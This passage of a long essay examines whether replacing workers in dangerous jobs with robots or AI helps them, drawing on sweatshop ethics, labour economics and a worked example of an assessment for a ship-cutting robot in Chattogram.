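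A smaller loss can do more harm to someone with no savings, unemployment benefit or pension. A displaced worker in Pittsburgh who lost a quarter of his income usually still had enough to eat. A family that lives on each day's wages may have to borrow at high interest or take a child out of school after a few weeks without work. Some children whom Bangladeshi factories dismissed in the 1990s ended up in more dangerous jobs, a risk that studies of middle-aged steelworkers would not detect.

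The American death rates should therefore not be applied to these workers. The estimated death rate in the sewers, 0.7 to 1.2 per 1,000, is close to the Pennsylvania figure for job loss, but this does not show that a sewer machine in Delhi causes as many deaths through unemployment as it prevents from gas. The true number of deaths from job loss could be much lower if the men quickly find other casual work, or higher if they don't.

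The dockworkers' settlement would also be hard to copy. They had a register that recorded who was entitled to what, a union that could close every port on the coast, and employers who had to negotiate with it. Subcontracted workers usually have none of these. India has the start of a register, because the NAMASTE programme has confirmed the details of nearly 90,000 sewer and septic tank workers. The government could use it to pay workers replaced by machines, but anyone missing from the list would be left out, as San Francisco's casual dockworkers were.

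### Workers displaced by AI

The evidence on AI is too recent to show long-term effects. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so by late 2026 even the first people to lose work to it had been without their old jobs for only four years. It took about three years for the Pennsylvania losses to become clearly permanent, and more than twenty to measure the effect on mortality.

Early studies looked mainly at occupations. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University reported that employment had fallen among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, compared with less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had made almost no difference to pay or hours by 2024. AI models have become far more capable since then,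 so the Danish result may be out of date.

If the American pattern holds, AI would be harming young people who are trying to enter an occupation while sparing those already in it, at least for now. This is the reverse of what happened to the telephone operators. These young people are not displaced workers in the usual sense, because they never had the job, and a settlement like the dockworkers' would not cover them. They may find other work, as the young women of the 1920s did, but AI can do many kinds of office work at once, while a telephone switch could only connect calls.

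To follow people who lose their jobs, researchers would need to know why they lost them, and employers' explanations aren't enough, as the disputed cuts at Covalen showed. But the cause matters less for measuring what happens to the workers afterward. Researchers with access to Irish tax records could compare the earnings of Dublin's former moderators with those of similar workers who kept their jobs, as Jacobson and colleagues did in Pennsylvania. The 1,108 annotators to whom Sama gave notice in Nairobi would be harder to follow, because many of them may now be doing informal work that doesn't appear in tax records.

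## Is it a benefit to take away a bad job?

Losing a job can reduce a person's earnings for years and even shorten their life. Yet people who automate dangerous work often assume that they are helping the workers they replace. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The work harms the people who do it.
2. A machine could do the work instead.
3. So using the machine would benefit those people.

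A job can harm people and still be the best option available to them, so the fact that it harms them doesn't show that taking it away benefits them. Similarly, a doctor who takes away a medicine with unpleasant side effects helps the patient only if the patient has recovered or can switch to something better. The argument also needs the premise that what the workers will have instead is better for them than the job was.

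That premise held for the West Virginia loggers, who went on logging from enclosed cabs. It is doubtful for Jony, the Delhi sewer cleaner who said that nearby factories offer longer hours and much less pay. Suppose that Arun, a hypothetical cleaner in Jony's position, earns 15,000 rupees a month in the sewers and could earn 10,000 in a factory. Over ten years he would earn 600,000 rupees more in the sewers, but at the death rates estimated earlier, he would also have a roughly 1% chance of dying there. Sensible people could disagree about whether the extra money is worth the risk, so the missing premise is partly a judgement about what matters to Arun, and he may not judge it as an engineer would.

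### The sweatshop debate

Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether taking away a bad job benefits the worker, mostly in connection with sweatshops. The British economist Joan Robinson wrote in *Economic Philosophy* (1962) that exploitation by capitalists was a small misery compared with "the misery of not being exploited at all". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her technical definition from the 1930s, under which, roughly, an employer exploits workers by paying them less than their labour adds to output. By that definition, nobody can exploit the unemployed. An employer who replaces an exploited worker with a machine ends the exploitation, but the worker may be no better off.

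Krugman's *In Praise of Cheap Labor* (1997) describes a bad job that disappeared without a better one to replace it. Several thousand people lived on Smokey Mountain, a garbage dump in Manila, and picked out scrap metal to sell. They put up with flies, stench and toxic waste because a family could clear about $10 a day, which was better than the alternatives. Then the police evicted them to improve the city's appearance before a summit. Krugman doesn't report what became of the families, but says jobs paying better than scavenging were still scarce.

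Krugman wrote mainly about factories that make shirts and sneakers for export. They pay very little, but they have to offer somewhat more than workers could get elsewhere. As factories multiply, they compete for workers, and wages rise even on farms. He points out that the average Indonesian's daily food intake rose from less than 2,100 calories in 1970 to more than 2,800. A national average can't show how much of that was due to factories, and in the Ethiopian experiment the factory jobs were no better than the alternatives. But if Krugman is right about how wages rise, automation weakens the process, because a factory that needs fewer people has less reason to compete for them. If machines cleaned Delhi's sewers, more men would also look for factory work, which could push Arun's other wage below 10,000 rupees.

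The philosopher Matt Zwolinski (2007), in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation*, built a more careful argument on the workers' own choice:

1. Most sweatshop workers choose their jobs, even if they have very few options.
2. Their choice is strong evidence that they prefer the job to those other options.
3. Taking the job away will therefore probably harm them.
4. The choice is also free enough that taking the job away would violate their autonomy.
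5. Harming people or violating their autonomy is wrong, other things being equal.
6. So taking sweatshop jobs away from people who would choose them is wrong, other things being equal.

Zwolinski compares poverty to a mugger who demands your money or your life. The victim has only two options, both bad, but a bystander who stopped him from handing over his wallet would make things worse. Likewise, poverty has left Arun with only the sewer and the factory, and removing the one he prefers leaves him just as poor.

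Premise 2 is weaker if workers don't understand the risk. A sewer cleaner who can no longer smell the gas may feel safe just when the air is most dangerous. Zwolinski replies that workers who don't know the risk should be informed of it, and that one worker's mistake is no reason to take the job from another who does know. Accepting a job is also much weaker evidence of a preference for it than still doing it ten years later, since most of the Ethiopian applicants who took factory jobs had left within the year.

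### How ending exploitation can hurt the victim

In an English maritime case that Zwolinski takes from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, the master of a ship in distress asked the master of a tugboat for help. The tug's master wanted £1,000 for a rope. The ship's master agreed, was rescued, and later went to court, which gave him back £800. Wertheimer uses the case to show that exploitation can benefit both sides. The ship's owner was far better off than he would have been without a rescue, but the tug's master exploited him by charging £800 more than a reasonable price.

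If the tug had sailed away, the ship would not have been exploited, but it would have sunk. An employer who replaces an exploited worker with a machine does something similar. Suppose a contractor receives 25,000 rupees a month for the work Arun does and pays him 15,000. Arun dislikes the danger and filth enough that he would move to the factory if his pay fell below 13,000. The sewer job is therefore worth 2,000 a month more to him than the factory job, and the contractor makes 10,000 from it. Many people would call that division unfair. If the contractor replaces Arun with a machine that does the same work for 14,000 a month, the contractor gains 1,000 and Arun loses 2,000. The exploitation and the danger are both gone, but Arun is worse off by his own reckoning, even counting his relief at leaving the sewer.

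A cheaper machine could leave both the contractor and Arun better off. If it cost 10,000 a month, it would save the contractor 5,000, enough to pay Arun 2,500 and keep the rest. But buying the machine would not oblige the contractor to pay Arun anything.

Wertheimer also identified the non-worseness claim, which makes exploitation harder to criticize. It holds that dealing with people can't be worse than leaving them alone if both sides benefit and consent, nobody else suffers, and there was no duty to deal with them. Most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt the claim, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Those who accept it can conclude either that exploitation is less bad than it seems or that ignoring people in need is worse than it seems.

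A contractor who automates stops dealing with Arun. If the non-worseness claim is true and nobody else suffers from the work, this is no moral improvement. If the claim is false, the contractor may have stopped doing something wrong, but Arun has still lost 2,000 rupees a month. A humanitarian claim is about the worker's welfare, which is a separate matter from whether the employer does wrong. Krugman suspected that many critics of sweatshops cared more about their own "fastidiousness", a wish not to benefit from work that makes them feel unclean, and a company can satisfy that wish by automating the work.

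#### Is buying a machine like banning the job?

Zwolinski's argument counts against bans, boycotts and regulations that make workers too expensive to hire, but much less against an employer who buys a machine. Zwolinski accepts that companies have no obligation to offer these jobs, and Arun's autonomy doesn't include a right to a contract that the contractor no longer wants. But premise 3, about harm, still applies, because Arun loses the option he preferred. The contractor may therefore be entitled to automate and still be wrong to say that doing so helps Arun.

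India's ban on hazardous cleaning is closer to what Zwolinski opposes, since it forbids a deal that Arun and the contractor both want. But his conclusion holds only "other things being equal", which puts the burden of proof on the government. The government has a good answer here, because the deal also endangers rescuers, who took no part in it.

### Who made the alternatives so bad?

Arun prefers the sewer because the factory pays so little, but we can also ask why he has no better choice. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice* (2004) that injustice can result from many people following ordinary rules, with no single culprit. In her view, everyone who takes part in the process shares a responsibility to change it, and those with more power can do more. In Arun's case, the process includes caste, poor schooling, contractors who ignore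 the minimum wage, and residents who want their drains cleared cheaply. We overlook all of these if we treat the factory's wage of 10,000 rupees as fixed.

Dissent's *What economists think about sweatshops* (1997) makes a related objection to Krugman, that suppressing workers' rights keeps them poor and keeps sweatshops going. Zwolinski partly agrees, since a job may not be an improvement overall if the factories offering it also close off workers' other options. He cites a government report from 2000 which found that none of El Salvador's 229 export factories, which employed about 85,000 workers, had a union with a collective contract, because factories fired and blacklisted people who tried to organize. But he says this damage has usually been done by the time someone applies for a job, and removing the job would only add to it.

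Young's and Zwolinski's arguments are compatible, because Young asks who should improve Arun's options, while Zwolinski asks what happens to Arun if someone removes the best one first. A company that makes sewer robots did not create the caste system, but on Young's view it has some responsibility once it profits from replacing people whom caste has confined to the work. A robot alone does not change the caste system, so a displaced cleaner may well end up in other work that higher castes avoid.

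### Why not make the job safe and fairly paid?

A contractor could also make the sewer job safer by testing the air and supplying breathing equipment, and pay a decent wage. Suppose the contractor pays Arun 18,000 rupees a month, spends 2,000 on equipment and still keeps 5,000. Compared with that job, being replaced by a machine and moving to the factory is a much larger harm to Arun than the 2,000 rupees calculated earlier.

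Philosophers disagree about what a fair wage would be. By Wertheimer's test, it is the wage people would agree on in a competitive market, where nobody can take advantage of another person's special vulnerability. According to Kuyumcuoğlu's *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, the philosopher Ruth Sample finds this test too conservative. Arun's case supports Sample. If Delhi has plenty of men who would clean sewers for 13,000 rupees, competition between them would push the wage down to about that level, and Wertheimer's test would make Arun's 15,000 generous. Sample looks instead at whether an employer profits from someone's unmet basic needs or from a past injustice, either of which could apply to Arun.

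Higher standards can also cost people their jobs. Zwolinski points out that if companies must either pay a living wage or hire nobody, then, oddly, a company does wrong by helping poor workers a little but not by never helping them at all. Fred Englander and Gordon Sollars looked for evidence that governments can regulate sweatshop wages without harming workers and found little. A city can't send its blocked drains to a cheaper country, as a company can with garment work, but it can buy a machine. A machine that costs 17,000 rupees a month is too expensive while Arun earns 15,000, but worth buying once employing him costs 20,000. Making a job safe and fair may therefore lead the city to automate it sooner. The job should still be made safe, but people who demand better conditions should also plan for the workers the machine will replace.

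#### What Arun's consent settles

Arun's agreement to clean sewers shows which of two options he prefers, but not that the contractor treats him properly. The ship's master also agreed to pay £1,000, and the court still gave most of it back. Zwolinski accepts this and gives the example of a kidnapper who asks a captive which of two meals she would like. Serving her the other meal would wrong her further, but serving the one she chose wouldn't excuse the kidnapping. Similarly, Arun can have a claim to breathing equipment and also a reason to object if someone "rescues" him from the job.

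The philosopher Allen Wood, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two ways to prevent exploitation. A government can interfere with an exploitative deal, or redistribute resources so that people no longer need to accept it. If Arun had a secure income, he could refuse to enter a sewer without breathing equipment. Contractors who could no longer find anyone desperate enough would then have to offer better terms or buy machines. If they bought machines, the workers would already have left, so automation would displace nobody.

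### Work that should end even at a cost

Some writers think certain work is so degrading that society should abolish it, even if some workers would prefer to keep it. Oscar Wilde argued in *The Soul of Man under Socialism* (1891) that machines should work in coal mines, do "all sanitary services" and clean the streets. He thought no one could sweep a muddy crossing with dignity for eight hours in an east wind, and said that to sweep it with joy "would be appalling".

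Wilde also considered the replaced workers. He complained about a man who owns a machine that does the work of five hundred and keeps the profit while the five hundred go hungry. A company that quotes Wilde's hope for machines but keeps the profit is doing the same thing. His solution was for everyone to own the machines in common. Modern "post-work" writers have a similar programme, which Spencer describes in *Envisioning the Future of Work* (2026) as full automation together with a shorter working week and a basic income for all. Both proposals include the missing premise, because the workers would have something to live on.

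The best argument for abolishing manual sewer cleaning, even if Arun loses 2,000 rupees a month, is that it would help the children of the castes that do it. As long as the work belongs to a few castes, it marks their children as fit for sewers, including those who never go near one. This is a good reason to end the work, but it doesn't explain why Arun should pay for it. If the benefit goes to a whole community, or to a country that wants to be rid of untouchability, the public can afford to make up his loss.

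The political philosopher Michael Walzer proposed a different remedy in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). Societies tend to push their hardest and dirtiest work onto people they already look down on, and then look down on them more for doing it. Walzer wanted citizens to share at least some of this work, so that it would no longer mark out a lower class. He thought mining required too much experience for everyone to take a turn, so he suggested treating miners somewhat like conscripts, with the public paying for safety research, medical care and early retirement.

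Kandiyali, in *Sharing Burdensome Work*, defends a version of Walzer's proposal and argues that sharing would also make people appreciate one another's labour more. He considers three objections: that sharing restricts freedom, that it is inefficient, and that it prevents trades that both sides want. All three apply to the sewers. Beginners in a tank full of gas would be more likely to die than Arun, and Arun might happily take a lawyer's turn for a fee. But the proposal shows how little a city values the people who do the work now, because if Delhi's judges and property owners had to take turns in the sewers, the city would probably find the money for machines quickly.

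### Pride in stigmatized work

Wilde's remark about the muddy crossing assumes that an outsider can judge what a job is like. The American sociologist Everett Hughes doubted this. In *Work and the Self* (1951), he noted that every occupation includes some "dirty work", and that its effect on a person's standing depends on the rest of the job. Doctors handle parts of the body that disgust most people, and are admired for it. Janitors in Chicago hated their tenants' garbage but took pride in looking after the building. *How Can You Do It?* (1999), by Blake Ashforth and Glen Kreiner, describes how workers in stigmatized jobs protect their self-respect. They may emphasize the purpose of the work, judge themselves by standards that outsiders don't know, or concentrate on the parts that carry no stigma.

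Riek and Irani (2025), in *The Future Is Rosie?*, use such findings to dispute the claim that nobody wants the jobs that robots take. Riek, who builds robots, and Irani, who studies technology workers, say they constantly hear this claim from colleagues. They accept that robots are well suited to cleaning up toxic waste and clearing landmines, but argue that many other jobs are "dirty" or "dull" only because of how employers treat the people who do them. Caring for an old person can be safe and rewarding with enough time, proper equipment and decent pay, and a repetitive task is less dull if workers set their own pace or alternate it with other tasks. They add that people who look down on dirty work often create it for others.

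One of their examples shows a machine taking away the wrong part of a job. A nursing home in Japan tried a robot called Hug, which moves patients and could have saved care workers from serious back injuries. Within days it was in a closet, because residents found it uncomfortable and staff felt it stopped them from caring for people with their own hands, which they valued most. When one of the two researchers was setting up a robot in a North American hospital, the first thing a nurse said was "Oh, you're here to take my job away."

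The evidence on pride has limits, though. Sociologists mostly meet people who stayed in a job, not those who hated it and left. Pride can also help people bear work they would give up for another job at the same pay. And workers may be proud of one part of a job while another part hurts them, as the janitors were. Riek and Irani conclude that workers are the best judges of what to keep and what to eliminate. That is right about the tasks, but a worker who says "I want to keep this job" is also comparing it with the alternatives, just as Arun does when he agrees to enter a sewer.

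#### What money can't replace

A worker who loses a job loses things that compensation doesn't cover. Gheaus and Herzog, in *The goods of work (other than money!)*, list four: becoming excellent at something, contributing to other people's lives, belonging to a community, and gaining recognition. They argue that a just society has to care about how these goods are distributed as well as how much people earn. *Good Work* objects that their account gives too little weight to contribution, because most people will want to work only if they care about doing something for others.

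Arun's job does well on some items on this list and badly on others. He contributes a great deal, because the streets would fill with sewage if nobody did his work. He has probably learned to find blockages quickly, and he relies on his crew. But many of the people who benefit from his work treat him as unclean. The table compares his current job with what he might have after a machine arrives.

| What Arun gets instead | Rupees per month | Risk from gas | Goods of work |
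|---|---|---|---|
| The factory job | 10,000 | none | loses his skill and crew, may escape some of the stigma |
| The factory job and compensation | 12,000 | none | the same |
| His old pay without any work | 15,000 | none | loses all that came with the job |
| A job on the machine's crew | 15,000 | much lower | keeps most of them, and may gain some respect |

The factory job leaves Arun worse off, and compensation of 2,000 rupees only makes up for the loss as he values it. Full pay without work looks generous, and a post-work writer would recommend it, but some economists would hesitate. Spencer quotes Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who cite studies in which people were willing to give up considerable money rather than stop working and live on transfers. Arun might feel differently, since those studies did not look at sewer work.

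The job on the machine's crew is the only option in the table that is at least as good as the old job in every column, but it is also the hardest to offer to everyone. A truck in Delhi needs about three people, so if it does the work of ten, seven of Arun's workmates will have to settle for one of the other options.

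## How an AI developer can test a humanitarian claim

The company that designs and sells the machine partly determines whether someone in Arun's position gets a job on the machine's crew. Such developers often say they will spare people bad work, and they can check much of that claim before the first sale.

### What robot makers promise and where their robots work

Figure, a Californian company, says on its website that its humanoid robots "will eliminate the need for unsafe and undesirable jobs". Its competitor Agility Robotics makes Digit, a two-legged robot that carries containers. Agility's Peggy Johnson told Fortune (2024) that Digit takes on tasks that people don't want, or that an ageing workforce can't or shouldn't do. Meta made a similar but milder claim about reviewing graphic posts.

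So far these robots work mostly in car plants and warehouses. Humanoid Guide's *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility* reports that an earlier Figure model placed parts on a BMW production line in an 84-second cycle, and that its successor now sequences parts at the same plant. Digit has worked more than 65,000 hours, about as much as 33 people work in a year, at nine sites for customers such as the logistics company GXO and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm. BMW Group planned to start piloting another company's humanoid at its Leipzig plant in summer 2026.

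Carrying containers all day can ruin a person's back, so these robots may well prevent injuries. But this work is far less deadly than logging or cleaning sewers. Robots go first to places with flat floors, repetitive tasks and customers who can pay. According to *Figure Promises First General-Purpose Humanoid Robot* (Ackerman, 2023), Figure announced at launch that its robots would first address labour shortages and only "over time" eliminate unsafe jobs. The early sales are therefore consistent with Figure's promise but don't yet provide much evidence for it.

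A labour shortage helps the humanitarian case in one way, because a robot that fills a vacancy displaces nobody. But Riek and Irani argue that the causes of shortages are rarely technological. People may stay away because the pay doesn't cover childcare and transport, or because the workplace is unsafe. An employer who can't fill a job might have to raise the wage or make the work safer, and a robot removes some of that pressure.

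### Removing the hazard without removing the job

Safety engineers rank ways to control a hazard by how well they generally work. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls* has five levels, with the most effective at the top. The right-hand column applies them to cutting up ships.

| Level | What it means | Example in a shipbreaking yard |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | remove the hazard at its source | drain and clean a tank so that no gas can collect |
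| Substitution | use something safer | cut with hydraulic shears instead of a gas torch |
| Engineering controls | keep the hazard away from people | lower steel by crane, blow fresh air into tanks |
| Administrative controls | change how people work | test the air before each entry, stop cutting at night |
| Protective equipment | shield each worker | masks with their own air supply |

Cleaning a tank protects everyone who enters it, without relying on each worker to wear a mask correctly every time. NIOSH advises employers to use protective equipment when better controls are not yet ready or not enough. It also says that eliminating a hazard is often simplest and cheapest at the design stage, when a developer still has choices. A safer substitute can bring new risks. The continuous miner, for example, replaced blasting but raised more dust.

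"Elimination" here means removing the hazard. A robot that replaces a ship cutter removes the worker instead, and the gas stays in the tank. Most of the measures in the table would let cutters keep their jobs, although one worker with shears may replace several with torches. A developer who wants to help cutters should therefore compare the robot with these measures as well as with current conditions in the yard.

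The humanitarian case for replacing people is strongest when nothing in the hierarchy works well enough. A deminer can't clear a minefield without going near mines, and a moderator can't judge a video without seeing it.

### The tools that already exist

#### A worksheet for roboticists

Nakajima and colleagues offer a one-page worksheet for judging whether a job is dull, dirty or dangerous. Users gather evidence on injuries and exposures, stigma, routine and autonomy, and what workers see as good and bad about the job. They also check whether they have consulted several kinds of source and considered how each might be biased.

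The worksheet would stop an engineer from automating the part of a job that people like best. It doesn't cover what happens to workers who lose the job, or who should pay them. Nakajima and colleagues tried it on refuse collection and plan a study of how roboticists use it. They acknowledge that such tools often go unused because adapting them takes too much effort, so they are building a database of existing evidence to reduce that effort.

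#### The shared-prosperity guidelines

*Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* (2023) is a much broader tool from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and campaigners. It lists 10 signs that an AI system may help workers and 18 signs that it may harm them. The warning signs include tasks moving to lower-paid jobs, closer monitoring, and training data that a company collected without consent or payment. A developer goes through all 28 signs with the affected workers and marks each one as present unless its likelihood is zero. The developer then records who gains and who loses, including at suppliers, customers and competitors.

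Under the guidelines, eliminating more than 10% of a job's tasks, weighted by their importance, calls for closer attention. The guidelines make an exception for work with "unmitigable risks" to physical or mental health, under which automating that work can be highly desirable. A developer can judge whether a risk fits that description by going through the five levels of the hierarchy of controls and seeing how much danger remains.

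The guidelines are stricter than the break-even calculations used earlier for the hypothetical mine. They reject "net benefit" because the people who gain are often not the people who lose, and they call for a separate remedy for each harm. That is a good rule for deciding what a company owes people. A break-even calculation is still useful for finding machines that would do more harm than good in total, regardless of who bears the harm.

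The guidelines describe expensive labour-saving machines as generally inappropriate for poorer countries, which have plenty of workers and too few good jobs. This complicates humanitarian claims for automation, because many of the most dangerous jobs are in those countries. If a company followed this advice without exceptions, it would not sell a sewer robot in India, and men would go on dying in the sewers. Ignoring the advice, however, might leave thousands of families without an income.

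#### AI that complements workers

Many economists advise developers to build AI that complements workers instead of replacing them. The guidelines distinguish the two by what happens when the system gets cheaper. The system complements a group of workers if employers then want more of their labour, and substitutes for them if employers want less. Cheaper gas detectors might keep a yard open and its cutters employed, while cheaper cutting robots would reduce the demand for cutters.

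*AI and Shared Prosperity* (Klinova and Korinek, 2021) proposes a framework that also counts an effect on the wider economy. A machine that raises productivity makes society richer, and people spend some of the extra money on things other workers produce. A developer should therefore estimate the jobs created elsewhere as well as those lost. But new jobs in Dhaka's shops may do little for a 50-year-old cutter in Chattogram.

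The advice is also hard to follow. Klinova, writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, says developers have few reliable ways to tell in practice which kind of AI they are building. A system can change from one kind to the other. Riek and Irani describe perfumers at the fragrance company Symrise and personnel staff at the bank JPMorgan Chase who worked closely with AI tools meant to assist them. Within about a year, the staff had unwittingly trained the tools to do key parts of their jobs.

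Riek and Irani recommend giving workers more say over whether and how automation arrives, designing for the quality of jobs rather than productivity, and slowing development so that more people can influence it. They have tested robot prototypes with hospital and factory staff, who worried about losing their jobs but also thought of ways robots could improve those jobs. Riek and Irani don't think consulting individual users is enough, because users may like a robot that management later turns against them. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Vision for Centering Workers in Technology Development* suggests partnerships between university researchers and unions, which would give workers an organization to speak for them.

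#### Has anyone used them?

Partnership on AI's *Endorsements* includes statements supporting the guidelines from people at OpenAI, Intel and the robotics company Intrinsic, but praise from an employee doesn't mean the company has assessed a product. Andrew Kortina, who co-founded the payment company Venmo, asked in his endorsement when corporations had last put the right thing ahead of the most profitable one.

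CECP's *AI Employee Voice Scorecard* (2025) helps companies judge how well they listen to staff when adopting AI, and draws partly on the guidelines. Partnership on AI's *When Companies Listen to Employees About AI, Everyone Benefits* reports that IBM interviewed employees about how they would want AI used in their jobs, and that the data company EXL surveyed 5,500 of its staff about its rules for AI. Both companies were already interested in their employees' views, and the people they consulted were keeping their jobs.

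No developer appears to have published a full assessment of a product that replaces people in dangerous work. Worker protection seems weak more generally. The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) finds that companies do not demonstrate adequate protections for workers as AI changes their jobs.

### Eight questions, applied to a ship-cutting robot

The existing tools leave gaps, especially about displaced workers and about what would prove a claim wrong. A developer could cover most of these with eight questions:

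1. What is the hazard, and how do we measure it?
2. What do the workers say about the job?
3. Could the job be made safe without replacing them?
4. Who would lose their work, and what claim would they have?
5. Who would train, supervise and repair the system?
6. Who would pay?
7. What will we measure afterwards?
8. What result would show that the claim was wrong?

Suppose a company wants to sell ship-cutting robots to ten certified yards in Chattogram that already have cranes and hard floors. Every figure in this example is invented except the wage, which is the 600 taka a shift (about $1,500 for 300 shifts) that the ship cutter Delwar Hossain earned.

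#### The hazard and the workers' views

The yards employ 1,000 cutters, and about 3 die each year. The company checks hospital and union records as well as the yards' own, because a yard may leave out deaths among subcontractors' workers. On average, 2.4 of the yearly deaths happen on decks and other open parts of the ship, and 0.6 happen in tanks. Cutters spend only a tenth of their time in tanks, so an hour there is more than twice as dangerous as an hour outside. Smoke also damages cutters' lungs, and the company measures this damage with breathing tests because accident counts would not include it.

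The company then chooses 60 cutters by lottery, interviews them away from the yards, and pays them for their time. Of these, 48 never want to enter a tank again, but 41 want to go on cutting in the open. They are skilled at it, and it pays better than carrying steel. An engineer who asked only whether ship cutting was dangerous would have missed this difference between tank work and open-air work.

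#### A safer job and two robots

The company's safety engineer goes through the hierarchy of controls and recommends cleaning and ventilating the tanks, keeping people away from steel as the crane lowers it, and supplying better masks. These measures would cost $300 per cutter a year and reduce deaths from 3 to 1 (0.6 in the open and 0.4 in tanks).

The company has two possible products. The deck robot is a large machine that cuts plates in the open but doesn't fit into tanks. The tank robot is small, hangs from a cable and does only the tank work. The yards would use the tank robot alongside the safety measures for everyone else.

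| | Workers kept | Workers displaced | Deaths at work per year | Deaths per 1,000 workers kept | Yearly cost compared with now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | none |
| Safety measures only | 1,000 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | $300,000 more |
| Deck robot | 200 | 800 | 0.6 | 3.0 | $300,000 less |
| Tank robot and safety measures | 950 | 50 | 0.6 | 0.6 | $420,000 more |

The deck robot reduces deaths by 80%, but the average risk for the workers who stay is the same as before. Half of them operate robots from a control room, at almost no risk. The other half now cut in tanks all day and die at a rate of 6 per 1,000, twice the old average.

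Compared with no change, the deck robot prevents 2.4 deaths a year and displaces 800 people, so the break-even point is 3 extra deaths a year per 1,000 displaced workers. It prevents only 0.4 more deaths a year than the safety measures, so against them the break-even point falls to 0.5. Nobody knows how many deaths job loss causes among Bangladeshi ship cutters, but the figure for the Pennsylvania men was between 1.1 and 1.5. The tank robot and the safety measures together prevent as many deaths as the deck robot and displace 750 fewer people.

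#### Displacement, training and repairs

The deck robot would displace 800 cutters. Most of them work for subcontractors and have no written contract, so it is unclear whom they could ask for compensation. The company therefore needs to list the cutters' names before any robot arrives. The tank robot would displace only 50 people, or 5% of the workforce, and the yards could probably avoid dismissals by not replacing cutters who leave.

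Both robots learn from recordings of skilled cutters. The company tells the cutters what the recordings are for, pays them and lets them refuse. It also keeps the controls in Chattogram and trains cutters to use them, because if it moved the controls to a cheaper country, the yards could dismiss the operators too.

Repairs could expose workers to the hazard again. When a tank robot gets stuck, a supervisor in a hurry may send someone in to free it. The company fits a winch that can pull the robot out and forbids anyone to enter until the tank is clean and the air is safe.

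#### Who pays

The yards would choose the deck robot. Renting 50 of them at $18,000 each a year would cost $900,000 and save $1.2 million in wages. The tank robots would cost $225,000 and the safety measures $270,000, while the yards would save only $75,000 in wages.

If the yards break 250,000 tonnes of ships a year, the better option costs an extra $1.68 a tonne. Shipowners could easily pay this, but they have little reason to unless a law or a customer requires it. The company could lower its price or ask a development bank for a subsidy. If nobody covers the extra cost, the company will be under pressure to sell the deck robot and keep defending it on humanitarian grounds.

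Compensation for the cutters displaced by the deck robot would also be hard to finance from the savings. Giving each of the 800 cutters a year's wages would cost $1.2 million, or four years of the yards' savings. Their low pay makes the settlement cheap by the standards of rich countries, but it also means that the yards save little by replacing them.

#### Checking the claim afterwards

All ten yards introduce the safety measures at once, because they don't depend on a robot. Five yards chosen by lottery get tank robots immediately, and the other five get them two years later. The company can then compare the two groups.

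The company would learn almost nothing from counting deaths alone. With the safety measures in place, the expected number of deaths across five yards in two years would be one even without the robot, with a 37% chance of none. The company therefore also counts how often people enter tanks, how often gas alarms sound, and how many workers need hospital treatment. An outside researcher phones everyone on the original list twice a year, including those who have left, to ask about their health and income.

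Before the first sale, the company publishes the results that would make it withdraw its claim:

- People enter tanks more than a quarter as often as in the yards without robots.
- Hand cutters have more hospital injuries per hour than those in the yards without robots.
- Displaced cutters earn at least 10% less, on average, than similar cutters who stayed.

The deck robot would fail the test before any trial, because it doubles the risk for the people left in the tanks. The company could still sell it as a way to save labour, but honest advertising would state that it reduces both deaths and jobs by 80%.

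### Four objections

#### Compensation is the government's task

Governments, unlike robot companies, can tax everyone who gains from a machine and support everyone who loses, whatever the cause. The German government paid for the miners' settlement, and it would be unreasonable to expect a start-up to run a pension system. The guidelines also assign most of the responsibility for sharing the gains to the employers who use a machine.

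A company that says it is helping workers is making a claim about what will happen to them. If that claim depends on compensation, the company should know whether the government will pay it. If the government won't, the company can arrange for someone else to pay, choose a design that displaces fewer people, or stop making the claim.

#### Delay costs lives

This is the most serious objection, especially to Riek and Irani's call for slower development. If the deck robot were the only alternative to the yards as they are, each month of delay would result in 0.2 more deaths. People who want more consultation should count those deaths too.

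In the example, however, the safety measures prevent 2 of the 2.4 deaths, and the yards can start them immediately. With those measures in place, delaying the tank robot by three months would lead to about 0.1 additional deaths. A company can also interview workers and collect injury records while its engineers build the machine. For demining, which has no comparable way to protect people, a developer should start with a short assessment and learn the rest during use.

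#### A rival will build it anyway

Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, told Fortune that technological advances, whether dishwashers or humanoid robots, are inevitable. If a competitor is about to sell the same deck robot, one company's refusal won't save the cutters' jobs for long.

The same reasoning reduces the credit the company can take. If its rival would arrive a year later, the company has prevented one year of deaths, or 2.4, and brought forward the loss of 800 jobs by a year. It can't count every life the machine will ever save while treating the lost jobs as inevitable. The rival also may not build the tank robot, which brings in less money, so a company that cares about cutters could do more good by building it.

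#### Developers can't foresee how customers will use a machine

The maker of a humanoid robot can't assess in advance every job the robot might do, but it usually knows who its first customers are and what they want the robot to do. The guidelines recommend repeating the assessment as a product develops, which suits a general-purpose machine better than one long study at the start.

The maker may also keep some control after delivery. Robotics 24/7's *10 humanoid robot companies preparing for commercial deployment* reports that Agility supplies Digit to GXO and Schaeffler as a service instead of selling it. A company that rents out robots can require injury data and end the contract if a customer breaks its terms. Someone who publishes software for anyone to download has much less control and should make narrower promises.

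### What a developer controls

| Who | What they control |
|---|---|
| Developer | which tasks the machine takes over, the price, the choice of customers, contract terms, pay for annotators and operators it hires, public claims |
| Employer | dismissals and retraining, wages, the pace of work, monitoring, how to share the savings |
| State | inspection and prosecution, redundancy pay, unemployment benefits, rules on migration |

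Design probably gives a developer the most influence, because a yard can't easily turn a deck robot into a tank robot. Contracts are weaker but still useful. A developer could require its customers to keep a register of displaced workers and offer them the first operator jobs. Partnership on AI also suggests vetting customers and using location limits to stop a system from working where workers have little protection. A developer could also rent robots to workers' cooperatives, though Delhi's truck owners had little control over their machines.

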